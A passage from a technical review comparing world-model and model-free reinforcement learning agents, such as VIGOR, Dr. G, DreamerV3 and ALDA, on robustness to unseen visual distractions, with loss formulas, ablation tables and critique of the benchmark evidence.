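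In the second stage, a new world model learns the target task from its own experience, with actions and rewards. A distillation loss pulls its latent variables toward those of the video model:

$$L_{distill} = \mathrm{KL}\big(z_{video}\,\|\,z_{task}\big)$$

The weight on this loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01 during training, so the video model has the most influence at the start. Wang and colleagues avoid copying the video model's parameters because further training can overwrite what it learned, especially when the two tasks differ in appearance or motion.

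Most of the DisWM experiments measure how fast agents learn when the colours change halfway through training, but one tests an unseen distraction. It uses DrawerWorld, in which a simulated robot arm opens or closes a drawer against surfaces of different textures. The agents trained with a grid texture, switched to wood midway, and were tested on metal. DisWM closed the drawer in 77% of attempts and opened it in 70%. The corresponding figures were 37% and 23% for ContextWM, another world model pretrained on videos, and 3% and 43% for TD-MPC2.

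DisWM keeps its reconstruction loss, so varied data and reconstruction can work together. It is less clear how much the variety contributes. Removing the distillation loss or the separation of properties slowed learning on cheetah-run, but Wang and colleagues did not report results for the same agent pretrained on plain videos. They leave backgrounds that change over time, the hardest case for reconstruction, to future work.

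### Whether augmentation anticipates the test

One objection is that the designer of an augmentation has guessed what the test will contain. Random overlay blends photographs of natural scenes into the training images, and the usual benchmark then plays natural videos in the background. Success on that benchmark may reflect a good guess, and be weak evidence of how an agent would handle distractions the designer didn't anticipate.

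Some results fit this objection. SODA with random convolution averaged 850 with new colours but 583 with video backgrounds. Hansen and Wang suspect that convolution covers fewer kinds of variation, such as local changes in colour and texture. Hansen and colleagues found that SVEA learned about equally well with each of six augmentations, but its score on new colours depended heavily on which one they used. Some augmentations build in even more knowledge of the scene. *MaDi* (2023), which trains an agent to mask distracting pixels, tests one called splice that needs prior knowledge of the environment to set its colour thresholds.

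SODA with overlays averaged 826 with new colours and 810 with videos, even though blended photographs look little like a recoloured scene. Park and colleagues describe VIGOR's robustness as independent of the augmentation, because it also generalised well when random convolution or SRM replaced overlay. But they tested this on three tasks, overlay still did better than convolution, and all three augmentations change appearance without changing geometry.

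Changes in camera angle show that shared limit. Huang and colleagues trained DrQ with SRM to open the drawer from one camera angle. On the grid texture, success fell from 89% to 76% when they turned the camera by 10 degrees, and to zero when they turned it by 120 degrees. Park and colleagues also report that camera rotation remains difficult for VIGOR. Random shifts do not prepare an agent for this, because they move the whole picture without changing the perspective.

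Training an agent on the same kind of images used in the test may not help much if the agent learns the task poorly. Hansen and Wang trained one version of SAC on the randomised colours used in the test. On a task where a robot arm pushes a cube, it scored 7.8 with those colours, barely above the 7.2 of SAC trained without them. SODA with overlays scored 18.0 without training on those colours.

### Training on one fixed distraction

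Training data can include a distraction and still lack variety. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, DrQ+BC coped with the distraction it had trained on but not with a new one.

A linear example suggests why varied training images help. Suppose a background consists of 100 numbers, all zero in the plain scene, and a policy starts with small random weights on them. A fixed distraction sets the numbers to one pattern. Training on a mixture of plain and distracted images removes the policy's response to that pattern, but the background can change in 99 other independent directions. On average, a new random pattern would still add 99% as much squared error as it did before training. Training on 60 unrelated patterns would reduce this to 40%.

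Natural scenes share more structure than random patterns, so a network may need fewer examples of them. This would fit the levelling-off in Stone and colleagues' tests on new videos.

It is unclear what this view counts as a "kind" of change. Training with blended photographs prepared SODA for new colours, but training with one distraction did not prepare DrQ+BC for another from the same suite. Unless researchers define the kinds before the test, they can make the view fit either result afterwards. The strict version, that an agent ignores only what training has shown to be irrelevant, is also too strong. Offline DV2 kept much of its performance under mild unseen distractions, although it was trained without varied images or augmentation.

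## Tests of agents trained only on clean images

Two studies have tested world-model and model-free agents trained only on clean images, and their results for Dreamer differ widely. Dreamer scored 1 out of 1,000 on walker-walk when Ha and colleagues played videos behind the walker. Park and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on the same task with seven types of distraction, and it averaged 795.5.

### Dr. G's losses

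Dr. G replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with three others and keeps the rest of Dreamer's training.

One loss matches the shifted and blended copies of each frame. The encoder turns the blended copy of frame $i$ into $z_i^h$, and a slowly changing duplicate of the encoder turns the shifted copy into $z_i^s$. A learned matrix $W$ scores how well any two encodings match. Training pushes up

$$J_E = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(z_i^{s\top} W z_i^h)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_i^{s\top} W z_j^h)}\right]$$

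where $j$ runs over all the frames in the batch. The fraction is the probability of picking the right blended frame. Suppose the right frame scores 3 and three others score 1, 1 and 0. The fraction is 20.1 / 26.5, or 0.76. If the encoder gave every frame the same encoding, the fraction would be only 0.25, so it has to tell the frames apart. The photographs don't help with this, because the shifted copies don't contain them. The walker's pose does.

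A loss of the same form matches the world model's predictions to the encodings of the blended frames. The inverse-dynamics loss is the squared error in inferring each action from two successive predictions, which is hard if the predictions no longer capture the body's movement.

Removing the inverse-dynamics loss lowered Dr. G's score considerably, and removing the loss on predictions made it perform very poorly. Ha and colleagues attribute the second result to the lack of a decoder, since without reconstruction the world model needs this loss to learn. So the ablation may partly measure how well each version learned the task rather than how well it performed on new backgrounds.

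### Dr. G's results

Ha and colleagues trained their agents for 500,000 steps in front of the plain backdrop, with three seeds per task. A video replaces only the sky in the easy test and the entire background in the hard test. The averages below cover six tasks: walker-walk, walker-run, cheetah-run, cartpole-swingup, cup-catch and hopper-hop.

| Agent | Kind | Walker-walk, easy | Walker-walk, hard | Six tasks, easy | Six tasks, hard |
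| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | Model-free | 104 | 49 | 116 | 77 |
| CURL | Model-free | 556 | 58 | 282 | 59 |
| SODA | Model-free, photo overlays | 768 | 381 | 493 | 244 |
| Dreamer | World model | 1 | 1 | 60 | 52 |
| DreamerPro | World model | 24 | 3 | 68 | 63 |
| Dr. G | World model, photo overlays | 902 | 782 | 560 | 509 |

Which kind of agent does better depends on whether the training images included overlays. Among agents trained without overlays, the model-free agent CURL beats both world-model agents on easy videos, and every agent scores near the bottom of the scale on hard ones. When training includes overlays, the world-model agent Dr. G outperforms the model-free agent SODA, mostly because of its scores on hard videos. On easy videos, SODA scores higher on cup-catch (875 to 701) and cartpole-swingup (758 to 572).

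CURL may outperform Dreamer mainly because it trains on random crops, rather than because it is model-free. Dreamer normally trains without augmentation, as plain SAC does here. Hansen and Wang report a score of 606 on walker-walk with easy videos for SAC with random crops, while Ha and colleagues list 104 for SAC without them. Cropping can't fully explain CURL's advantage, though, since DreamerPro trains on shifted images and still scores 24.

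Some of the model-free scores also appear to come from an earlier paper. On walker-walk, cartpole-swingup and cup-catch with easy videos, the average scores for CURL and SODA are identical to those Hansen and Wang published from five runs. If Ha and colleagues reused them, the table compares agents from two sets of experiments, which may differ in ways neither paper controls for.

### How VIGOR works

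VIGOR changes how TD-MPC2 trains and leaves its planner alone. Each training batch consists of short sequences of frames. VIGOR shifts the first frame of every sequence and then blends a photograph into half of them. The dynamics model $d$ predicts three steps ahead from these starting frames, with this loss at each step:

$$L_{DC} = \lVert d(\hat z_t, a_t) - z^{w}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat z_t$ is the encoding of the starting frame or, after the first step, the model's own previous prediction. The target $z^w_{t+1}$ is the encoding of the real next frame, shifted but not blended with the photograph, so any trace of the photograph left in the prediction adds to the loss. VIGOR's encoder loss, adapted from SODA, keeps the encodings of the two versions of a frame close together. Park and colleagues argue that without this loss, training on mixed starting frames can distort the encoder that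 the planner and the value estimates also use.

The next table gives scores under distraction for versions of VIGOR with parts removed. Each column averages two tasks.

| Version | Control Suite | Robosuite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither loss | 626.5 | 79.2 |
| Shifts only, no photographs | 690.2 | 113.4 |
| Encoder loss only | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| Prediction loss only | 770.2 | 211.0 |
| Photographs in every sequence | 516.0 | 188.6 |
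| Full VIGOR | 822.5 | 238.3 |

The version with neither loss has exactly the same averages as plain TD-MPC2 on these tasks, so it seems to be plain TD-MPC2, without blended photographs. If so, the table doesn't show what effect the photographs would have without the losses.

Most of VIGOR's gain depends on heavily altered images. Full VIGOR scores 196 points above the first row on the Control Suite tasks and 159 points above it on the Robosuite tasks. With shifts alone, the gains are 64 and 34 points, so heavy alteration accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on the Control Suite and about four fifths on Robosuite. VIGOR's success with other augmentations therefore shows only that it can use several kinds of heavy alteration.

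### VIGOR on DreamerV3

The DreamerV3 version of VIGOR keeps the decoder but trains it to reconstruct the shifted frame even when the encoder received a version blended with a photograph. Reconstruction therefore now rewards the model for ignoring the photograph.

The modified KL term serves as the prediction loss. The model also processes the shifted sequence separately and infers a distribution over latent variables from it. This distribution is the target for both the forecasts and the encoder's inferences from the mixed images. Park and colleagues kept DreamerV3's other settings unchanged.

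DreamerV3's average under distraction rose from 635.3 to 767.8 on the Control Suite, with gains on all six tasks. On Robosuite, its average rose from 64.3 to 98.1, mostly because door-opening improved from 35.0 to 175.2. Lifting fell from 23.7 to 12.6, and peg-in-hole barely changed.

### Scores across seven types of distraction

Park and colleagues trained every agent for a million gradient steps, with ten seeds per task. On the Control Suite they changed the colour of the body or background, played a background video, shifted the camera, or changed the light's colour, position or movement. Each change had an easy and a hard version, giving 14 settings. On Robosuite they used ready-made scenes that combine several changes, at three levels of difficulty.

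The comparison also includes SimGRL, a model-free agent that trains with shifted photo overlays, and HRSSM, a variant of DreamerV3 without a decoder. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Kind | Control Suite | Robosuite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrQ-v2 | Model-free | 626.1 [618.7, 633.6] | 41.0 [39.3, 42.8] |
| SVEA | Model-free | 726.2 [721.2, 731.2] | 82.8 [78.7, 87.0] |
| SRM | Model-free | 752.0 [747.2, 756.7] | 91.8 [87.2, 96.6] |
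| SimGRL | Model-free | 710.2 [706.4, 713.8] | 40.3 [38.3, 42.6] |
| TD-MPC2 | World model | 599.1 [592.2, 606.1] | 40.2 [39.2, 41.2] |
| DreamerV3 | World model | 635.3 [629.3, 641.3] | 64.3 [62.5, 66.3] |
| HRSSM | World model | 663.1 [657.8, 668.3] | 45.1 [44.3, 45.9] |
| Dr. G | World model | 623.7 [616.9, 630.4] | 54.0 [52.0, 56.3] |
| VIGOR | World model | 777.6 [773.6, 781.5] | 131.8 [124.9, 138.8] |

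Comparing DreamerV3 with DrQ-v2 is the closest test here of the claim, since neither has special protection against new backgrounds. On the Control Suite, their intervals overlap. If the two averages are treated as independent, they differ by 9.2 points, with an interval of roughly −0.4 to 18.8, so a tie is possible. On Robosuite, DreamerV3 is clearly ahead. TD-MPC2, the other unprotected world-model agent, is clearly behind DrQ-v2 on the Control Suite and level with it on Robosuite.

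Heavy augmentation matters more than the kind of agent. SVEA and SRM, both model-free, beat DreamerV3 on both benchmarks, by about 90 to 120 points on the Control Suite.

VIGOR clearly leads SRM on both benchmarks by mean score. Its lead is less certain by the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. On Robosuite, VIGOR's interquartile mean is 58.7 [50.8, 67.2] and SRM's is 50.5 [45.5, 55.6], and the intervals overlap. VIGOR's Robosuite mean also depends heavily on peg-in-hole, where its average of 332.6 makes up 63% of its total across the four tasks.

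In a separate test, Park and colleagues rotated the camera by up to 27 degrees in the easy version and up to 72 degrees in the hard one. None of these agents, of either kind, kept reliable control.

### How far to trust the intervals

An earlier anonymous draft of the VIGOR paper, *Improving Visual Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the same six Control Suite tasks and seven types of distraction, with five seeds. Some of its averages are very different.

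| Agent | Draft, five seeds | 2026 paper, ten seeds | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD-MPC2 | 670.2 | 599.1 | −71 |
| SVEA | 764.4 | 726.2 | −38 |
| SRM | 666.2 | 752.0 | +86 |
| VIGOR | 794.6 | 777.6 | −17 |

The intervals in the 2026 paper extend only four to eight points either side of the mean. They can describe the variation within one set of experiments, but evidently not the variation between sets, which may also differ in code and settings.

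SRM's rise comes from a single task, walker-stand, where it scored 142 in the draft and 933 in the final paper. With 933 on that task, SRM would have averaged 798 in the draft, slightly above VIGOR's 795. VIGOR's 26-point lead over SRM in the final paper is therefore unreliable, regardless of the intervals. Its lead over TD-MPC2 is much more reliable, at 124 points in the draft and 178 in the final paper.

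The draft also includes results for PIE-G, a model-free agent with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On Robosuite's door task under distraction, PIE-G succeeded in 92% of attempts and the draft's version of VIGOR in 38%. Their averages over two Robosuite tasks were 57% and 26%. The 2026 comparison omits PIE-G, so VIGOR ranks first on Robosuite only among the agents in the table.

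### The effect of one task

The near-tie between DreamerV3 and DrQ-v2 hides large differences between tasks.

| Task | DrQ-v2 | SRM | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | VIGOR | DreamerV3 with VIGOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker-walk | 731.5 | 730.2 | 642.2 | 795.5 | 811.3 | 927.7 |
| Walker-stand | 754.3 | 932.7 | 737.1 | 891.9 | 938.6 | 979.7 |
| Cheetah-run | 379.3 | 443.7 | 318.4 | 364.3 | 461.6 | 490.9 |
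| Reacher-easy | 501.8 | 858.2 | 621.9 | 758.5 | 899.0 | 925.2 |
| Cartpole-swingup | 668.3 | 745.7 | 631.1 | 733.5 | 746.0 | 825.2 |
| Finger-spin | 721.6 | 801.5 | 643.9 | 268.2 | 809.1 | 458.3 |
| Average without finger-spin | 607.0 | 742.1 | 590.1 | 708.7 | 771.3 | 829.7 |

DreamerV3 beats DrQ-v2 on four tasks, trails slightly on cheetah-run and performs very poorly on finger-spin. Excluding finger-spin, it leads by 102 points, and its average is close to SVEA's 723.5 on the same five tasks, even though SVEA trains on heavily altered images.

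The tie depends on finger-spin, although dropping a task after seeing the results is not a sound way to rank agents. The task belongs in the comparison if DreamerV3 learned it well and then lost the skill under distraction, but if it never learned the task properly, its score of 268.2 reflects poor skill and is weak evidence about robustness. Two remarks by Park and colleagues suggest a learning problem. They say that DreamerV3 itself performs poorly on finger-spin, and they attribute the large variation between seeds with VIGOR added (mean 458.3, standard deviation 441.4) to training.

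### What can be said about retention

Retention, the share of its clean score that an agent keeps under distraction, would settle the question about finger-spin, but calculating it requires clean scores. Park and colleagues show clean scores in plots but not in their tables, and Ha and colleagues give only scores under distraction. The published numbers still put some limits on what retention could be.

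The maximum score on clean images is 1,000, so dividing an agent's average score on distracted images by 1,000 gives the minimum share of its clean-image score that it kept on average. VIGOR kept at least 78%, DreamerV3 at least 64%, DrQ-v2 at least 63% and TD-MPC2 at least 60%. On walker-walk, DreamerV3 kept at least 79% of its lead over a random agent.

We can't use these minimums to rank the agents, because the ranking can change depending on which clean scores we borrow. On cheetah-run, DreamerV3 scored 364.3 under distraction and DrQ-v2 scored 379.3. Their clean scores in the experiments by Hutson and colleagues were 521 and 736, which would mean retention of 70% for DreamerV3 and 52% for DrQ-v2. But DreamerV3 scored 729 on clean images in another of the studies discussed earlier, which would lower its retention to 50%, just below DrQ-v2's.

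Comparing an agent with a modified version of itself is more informative. VIGOR's learning curves on clean images are nearly identical to TD-MPC2's, so the ratio of their scores under distraction is roughly the ratio of their retention. On the Control Suite, VIGOR's retention is about 1.3 times TD-MPC2's. Adding VIGOR to DreamerV3 noticeably lowered its clean score on cheetah-run but raised its score under distraction by 35%, so its retention must have risen by more than 35%.

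How much of its clean-image score an agent keeps also varies greatly with the type of distraction. Park and colleagues report that TD-MPC2 had a normalised score of about 0.05 with hard background videos and about 0.32 with hard changes to either background colour or light colour. In an experiment with a tenth of the training, TD-MPC2 reached about 0.80 on clean images. If its clean score after full training is between 0.80 and 1, it kept 5% to 6% of that score with the videos and 32% to 40% with the colour changes. SimGRL, which trains on photo overlays, reached about 0.79 with the same videos.

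On Robosuite, the DreamerV3 version of VIGOR scores well below the TD-MPC2 version on clean images, but its score hardly changes from the easy scenes to the extreme ones. It has the highest interquartile mean of all the agents in the hard and extreme scenes. Its lower overall average (98.1, against 131.8) is therefore partly due to weaker skill at the tasks rather than a lack of robustness.

### Why Dreamer fails in one study and not the other

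The number of seeds can't explain the difference. On walker-walk with easy videos, Dreamer's scores had a standard deviation of 2 over the three runs, and its average differed from DreamerV3's in the other study by 794 points.

There is also little sign that one test is harder than the other. Park and colleagues ran Dr. G's official code with ten seeds, so Dr. G appears in both studies and allows a rough check of the tests' relative difficulty. The next table covers the three tasks that the studies share and averages the easy and hard settings.

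| Task | Dr. G, Ha and colleagues | Dr. G, Park and colleagues | Dreamer, Ha and colleagues | DreamerV3, Park and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker-walk | 842 | 770 | 1 | 796 |
| Cheetah-run | 518 | 414 | 38 | 364 |
| Cartpole-swingup | 559 | 639 | 123 | 734 |
| Average | 640 | 607 | 54 | 631 |

Dr. G scores about the same in both studies, but the plain Dreamer agents' scores vary by a factor of nearly 12, so whatever differs between the studies affects Dreamer much more than Dr. G.

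The two headline numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because the mix of distractions could explain the difference. Ha and colleagues test only background videos on these tasks, and Dr. G's photo overlays prepare it for them. In the study by Park and colleagues, two of the 14 settings use videos. DreamerV3 could score zero in both and still average 795.5 on walker-walk if it averaged 928 in the other 12.

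However, DreamerV3 probably doesn't fail completely on videos. Park and colleagues report that its scores across the Control Suite drop sharply with hard videos and with hard changes to background colour, light colour and camera position. Suppose it scored a perfect 1,000 on walker-walk in the nine easiest settings and 500 with each of those three hard changes. It would need to average about 319 in the two video settings to reach an overall average of 795.5.

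Robosuite offers further evidence that Dreamer's failure is particular to videos. Ha and colleagues tested DreamerPro there too, and in the easy scenes it scored 389 on door-opening, close to SODA's 408 and not far below Dr. G's 465. In the hard scenes it still scored 341. The same agent scored 24 and 3 on walker-walk with video backgrounds. World-model agents without heavy augmentation evidently don't fail under every unseen distraction, even in the study where they look worst. (The Robosuite scores are not comparable across the two studies. Dr. G averages only 13.2 on door-opening in Park and colleagues' runs, so the rewards, the scenes or the training must differ.)

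The other main candidate explanation is the version of the algorithm. Ha and colleagues cite the 2019 Dreamer for their baseline. According to *MuDreamer*, DreamerV2 replaced Gaussian latent variables with categorical ones and rebalanced the KL term, and DreamerV3 changed the architecture to stabilise learning across tasks. A categorical variable takes one of a fixed set of values, so a strange image can't push it to an extreme value, as it can with a Gaussian one. That might make the later versions more robust, but neither study tests this.

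DreamerV3 is also much larger. Its latent state contains 10,240 numbers in Park and colleagues' experiments, compared with 230 for Dr. G, which follows the older Dreamer design. In those experiments, DreamerV3 without any protection against distractions does at least as well as Dr. G on the Control Suite and better on Robosuite. This suggests that the version of Dreamer matters, but the evidence is indirect because Park and colleagues didn't run the 2019 agent without Dr. G's changes, and Ha and colleagues didn't run DreamerV3.

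Dreamer's score of 1 on walker-walk is lower than the roughly 42 points that random actions earn. The video may have pushed the agent into the same bad posture in every run, or there may have been a fault in the training or evaluation. Scores on clean images from the same three runs would at least show whether the agent had learned to walk.

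## Separating the reconstruction loss from the rest of the world model

DreamerV3 differs from a model-free agent such as DrQ-v2 in at least four ways. It reconstructs images, predicts later latent states, carries a memory from frame to frame and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. Even if DreamerV3 clearly generalised better to unseen distractions, we would not know which of these differences was responsible.

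Other agents have some of these parts and lack others. SAC+AE, ALDA and SMG, for instance, are model-free agents with a decoder.

| Agent | Reconstructs images | Predicts later latent states | Memory beyond a few frames | Policy learns from imagined trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | No | No |
| SAC+AE, ALDA, SMG | Yes | No | No | No |
| TD-MPC2 | No | Yes | No | No, but it plans with its model |
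| HRSSM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A decoder in a model-free agent

SAC+AE is the agent behind the cheetah probe described earlier, in which reconstruction made the pose easy to recover. Yarats and colleagues built it by adding a decoder to SAC. The critic's error and this loss train its encoder together:

$$L_{AE} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(x_t \mid z_t) + \lambda_z \lVert z_t\rVert^2\big] + \lambda_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

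Here $z_t$ is the latent state and $\theta$ is the set of decoder weights. The two penalties keep both small and replace the KL term used in a VAE. Yarats and colleagues had tried a VAE first, but the random noise in its latent state made training unstable.

On clean images, SAC+AE matched two world-model agents, PlaNet and SLAC. SLAC combines a latent world model with a SAC policy. When Yarats and colleagues added coloured balls bouncing around behind the body, PlaNet and SLAC did drastically worse than SAC+AE. All three agents reconstruct images, so the decoder alone can't explain the gap. Yarats and colleagues attribute the gap to forward prediction, because a world model also has to predict the balls. The failure doesn't require planning, since SLAC picks its actions with an ordinary policy.

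However, SAC+AE also has a noise-free encoder. Because the agents trained with the balls in view, the result doesn't show how any of these encoders would respond to a new background.

Batra and Sukhatme (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, ran the clean-trained test. Their agent, ALDA, is also SAC with a decoder, and it trains without augmentation. Its encoder describes each frame with only 12 numbers, and ALDA pulls each number toward one of 12 stored values. With $f_j(x)$ for the encoder's output and $v_{jk}$ for the stored values, latent number $j$ is

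$$z_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, v_{jk}, \qquad w_{jk} = \frac{\exp(-\beta\,|f_j(x)-v_{jk}|)}{\sum_m \exp(-\beta\,|f_j(x)-v_{jm}|)}$$

With $\beta = 100$, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest stored value. Suppose the stored values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, as they are at the start of training, and the walker's hip angle normally gives 0.27. If a strange background pushes the encoder's output to 0.33, the nearest stored value is still 0.27 and the error disappears. If it pushes the output to 5, the latent number becomes 1, which is wrong but still a value the policy was trained on.

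Batra and Sukhatme trained agents on four Control Suite tasks with five seeds. One test changed the colours strongly, and the other combined a random background video with a shaking camera. ALDA beat SAC+AE, DARLA and the world-model agent RePo, which was designed to ignore distracting backgrounds. Only SVEA, which trains on images overlaid with photos, generally did better than ALDA, though ALDA matched it on some tasks. Every agent's score dropped severely in the video test.

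So a model-free agent with a decoder can outperform a world-model agent on unseen distractions. It is less clear that the decoder is the reason, because SAC+AE and DARLA also learn by reconstruction and did worse. The comparison also has no version of SAC without a decoder, so it doesn't measure what reconstruction adds.

### What else could make ALDA robust

Batra and Sukhatme credit the stored values. On walker-walk, they compared an earlier version of their latent model with BioAE, another autoencoder that separates properties but has no stored values to return to. BioAE did well in both tests at first, then slowly got worse during training. It learned by reconstruction throughout, so reconstruction didn't prevent the decline.

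Another of their experiments makes the explanation less certain, because lowering $\beta$ from 100 to 1 had little or no effect on generalisation. At $\beta = 1$, with evenly spaced values, an output of 0.27 gives the nearest value only about 14% of the weight, so ALDA blends all 12 values and corrects very little. In both settings, once the encoder's output is above the highest stored value, raising it further doesn't change the latent number. This limit may matter more than the correction. It would also fit the suggestion that DreamerV3's categorical latent variables protect it from extreme values.

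Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is another candidate because it shrinks the encoder's response to a background that never changes in training. ALDA applies very strong weight decay to its encoder, but Batra and Sukhatme don't test its effect separately.

Letting the critic help train the encoder lowered ALDA's score on walker-walk, in the training scene and in both distraction tests. This supports one premise of the argument for world models, that it is safer to train a policy on top of an encoder it can't change. SAC+AE's encoder does learn from the critic, which may partly explain why SAC+AE did worse.

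An agent can ignore distractions even when its latent numbers mix relevant and irrelevant properties. The paper offers a proof that this is impossible, but the two-number image from earlier is a counterexample. Latent numbers $p+b$ and $p-b$ both mix the pose with the background, but half their sum is $p$, so a critic that uses only the sum ignores the background. Keeping properties separate matters more for ALDA, because it adjusts each latent number on its own.

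*Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) applies the same combination of separated properties and stored values to simulated and real robots. Without augmentation, the method beat both reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning baselines and coped with some camera changes. It is not yet known whether it works for large models trained on massive datasets.

### Two decoders and a mask

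Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Focus On What Matters*, keep the decoder but try to stop it from filling the policy's latent state with background. Their agent, SMG, has one encoder and decoder for the foreground and another pair for the background. The foreground decoder also outputs a mask $M$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and SMG combines the two pictures:

$$x' = M \odot x^{+} + (1-M)\odot x^{-}$$

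If the mask is 0.9 at a pixel where the foreground picture has a red value of 180 and the background picture has 60, the combined red value is 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 60 = 168. Another loss keeps the mask to a chosen share of the image, which is 6% for the walker. The policy receives only the foreground encoder's output.

Unlike ALDA, SMG also trains on heavily altered images. Some are ordinary photo overlays. In others, SMG keeps the part of the image under its own mask and replaces the rest with a random picture, which closely imitates a test with new backgrounds.

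The table gives averages over cartpole-swingup, finger-spin and walker-stand. The agents trained with the plain background, and in the test, videos replaced everything in the scene except the body. SGQN is a model-free agent that uses saliency maps during training.

| Agent | Training scene | New videos | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrQ | 904 | 167 | 18% |
| SVEA | 897 | 559 | 62% |
| SGQN | 893 | 726 | 81% |
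| SMG | 928 | 876 | 94% |

Retention is a fair measure here because the agents start from nearly the same score. SMG kept 88% of its score on walker-walk and 85% on cheetah-run. None of the agents in this table has a world model, so an agent can keep most of its skill on unseen videos without one.

The ablations suggest a smaller role for reconstruction. SMG's average over five tasks fell from 749 to 331 without the loss that makes the critic give the same estimate for altered and unaltered images, a larger drop than from removing any other term. That version still had both decoders, but on the three tasks in the table it averages 414, which is better than DrQ but worse than SVEA, an agent with no decoder. Removing the limit on the mask's size reduced performance by 30% on average. Zhang and colleagues report no version without the main reconstruction loss, so its own contribution remains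 unknown.

SMG's robot results again don't isolate the effect of the decoders, because the agents also differed in augmentation. SMG trained with its own mixture of overlays and masked images, while the other agents trained with random convolution. On a task where an arm puts a peg into a box, SMG scored 237 in training and at least 219 in each of five altered scenes. The next best agent averaged 116 across the training and altered scenes.

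### Prediction without a decoder

TD-MPC2 has the opposite combination, a world model and no decoder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the lack of a reconstruction loss as the design choice that sets TD-MPC2 apart from the Dreamer line. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) notes that omitting this loss also saves a lot of computation.

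The loss in *TD-MPC2* (2023) has three parts. Leaving out the weights on each part, it is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\lambda^t\Big(\lVert \hat z_{t+1} - \mathrm{sg}(h(x_{t+1}))\rVert^2 + \mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t, r_t) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t, q_t)\Big)\right]$$

The encoder $h$ gives the dynamics model only the encoding of the first frame in each sequence. The dynamics model then predicts each $\hat z_{t+1}$ from its previous prediction and the recorded action. The first part of the loss compares that prediction with the encoding of the real next frame. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means training treats this encoding as a fixed target. The other two parts are cross-entropy losses, which are large when the model gives a low probability to the observed reward $r_t$ or to the target $q_t$ for future reward. The factor $\lambda$ makes later steps count for less.

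The first part has a trivial solution, which is for the encoder to give every image the same encoding. The prediction would then always be right and the loss would be zero. The reward and value losses rule this out, because a model can't predict different rewards from identical latent states.

TD-MPC2's losses don't require its encoder to represent the background, which should help when a video plays there during training. When the agent is trained on clean backgrounds and tested on new ones, though, it has the same weakness as an agent trained by reconstruction, because its losses don't constrain how the encoder responds to a background it hasn't seen.

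In Park and colleagues' tests of agents trained without distractions, DreamerV3, which uses a reconstruction loss, outscored TD-MPC2, which does not, by 36 points on the Control Suite and 24 on Robosuite. We would expect this if reconstruction helped, but the evidence is weak because the agents differ in other ways. DreamerV3 has a recurrent memory and categorical latent variables, which TD-MPC2 lacks. DreamerV3 also acts directly from its policy, while TD-MPC2 plans at every step, where compounding errors would hurt. The 36-point gap is also smaller than the 71-point change in TD-MPC2's own average between the paper's draft and final version.

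HRSSM is a closer match to DreamerV3, since it keeps the recurrent design and drops the decoder. It scored 28 points higher than DreamerV3 on the Control Suite and 19 points lower on Robosuite. If the decoder were the main source of robustness, HRSSM should have scored lower on both. But HRSSM also replaces the reconstruction loss with other losses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the decoder's effect either.

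*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but still lists robustness as an open problem.

### An encoder trained on actions

The cleanest way to study the encoder is to keep the policy's training algorithm the same and change only what the encoder learns from. *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* does nearly this with DrQ+BC, the model-free agent from the 2022 experiment. Its method, BPR, first trains the encoder to predict the recorded action. With $\phi$ for the encoder and $g$ for a small network on top of it, the loss is

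$$L_{BPR} = \mathbb{E}\left[2 - 2\,\frac{g(\phi(x))\cdot a}{\lVert g(\phi(x))\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}\right]$$

BPR's loss depends on the direction of the predicted action, not its size. If the predicted torques point 30 degrees away from the recorded ones, the loss is 2 − 2 cos 30°, or about 0.27. BPR then freezes the encoder, and DrQ+BC trains an actor and critic on its output.

The test used a million steps of medium and expert cheetah recordings with a distraction in them. Each cell below shows the score for ordinary DrQ+BC, then an arrow, then the score for DrQ+BC with the BPR encoder. Scores are out of 1,000 and averaged over six seeds.

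| Severity | Training distraction | New distractions | Plain scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 425 → 710 | 45 → 113 | 46 → 114 |
| Medium | 586 → 702 | 15 → 28 | 37 → 104 |
| Hard | 497 → 609 | 19 → 17 | 13 → 65 |

The argument for world models is that rewards and actions both carry too little information to train a robust encoder. Here, an encoder trained on actions alone did better than one trained on reward in eight of nine cells. So anyone extending the 2022 DrQ+BC result to cloned policies can't assume that the two kinds of encoder are equally brittle.

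The gains on new distractions are small in absolute terms, and they disappear at the hardest level. The agent scores 710 on its training distraction and 113 on a new one, so it still loses most of its skill. The baseline also looks undertrained, because Lu and colleagues reported 866 for DrQ+BC on a mild training distraction, about twice the 425 here. But their better-trained agent scored 45 on a new distraction, the same as the baseline here, so extra skill alone doesn't explain the 113. Freezing the encoder may explain some of it, because ordinary DrQ+BC keeps adjusting its encoder as the critic learns.

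### Four losses compared

BPR's distraction test does not include reconstruction, but *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) compares reconstruction with action-based training, using datasets of a million recorded steps each. The researchers trained the same encoder network with different losses, froze it, and then trained the same policy network by behaviour cloning. In the baseline, the encoder and policy learned together from the recorded actions.

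The distractions changed the body's colour, the camera position and the background. In the static version, the background and camera stayed fixed within an episode, while in the moving version both changed from frame to frame. The training data contained many distractions, and the tests drew new ones from the same distribution, so these are new-distraction tests. The policies below learned from expert recordings, separately for each condition.

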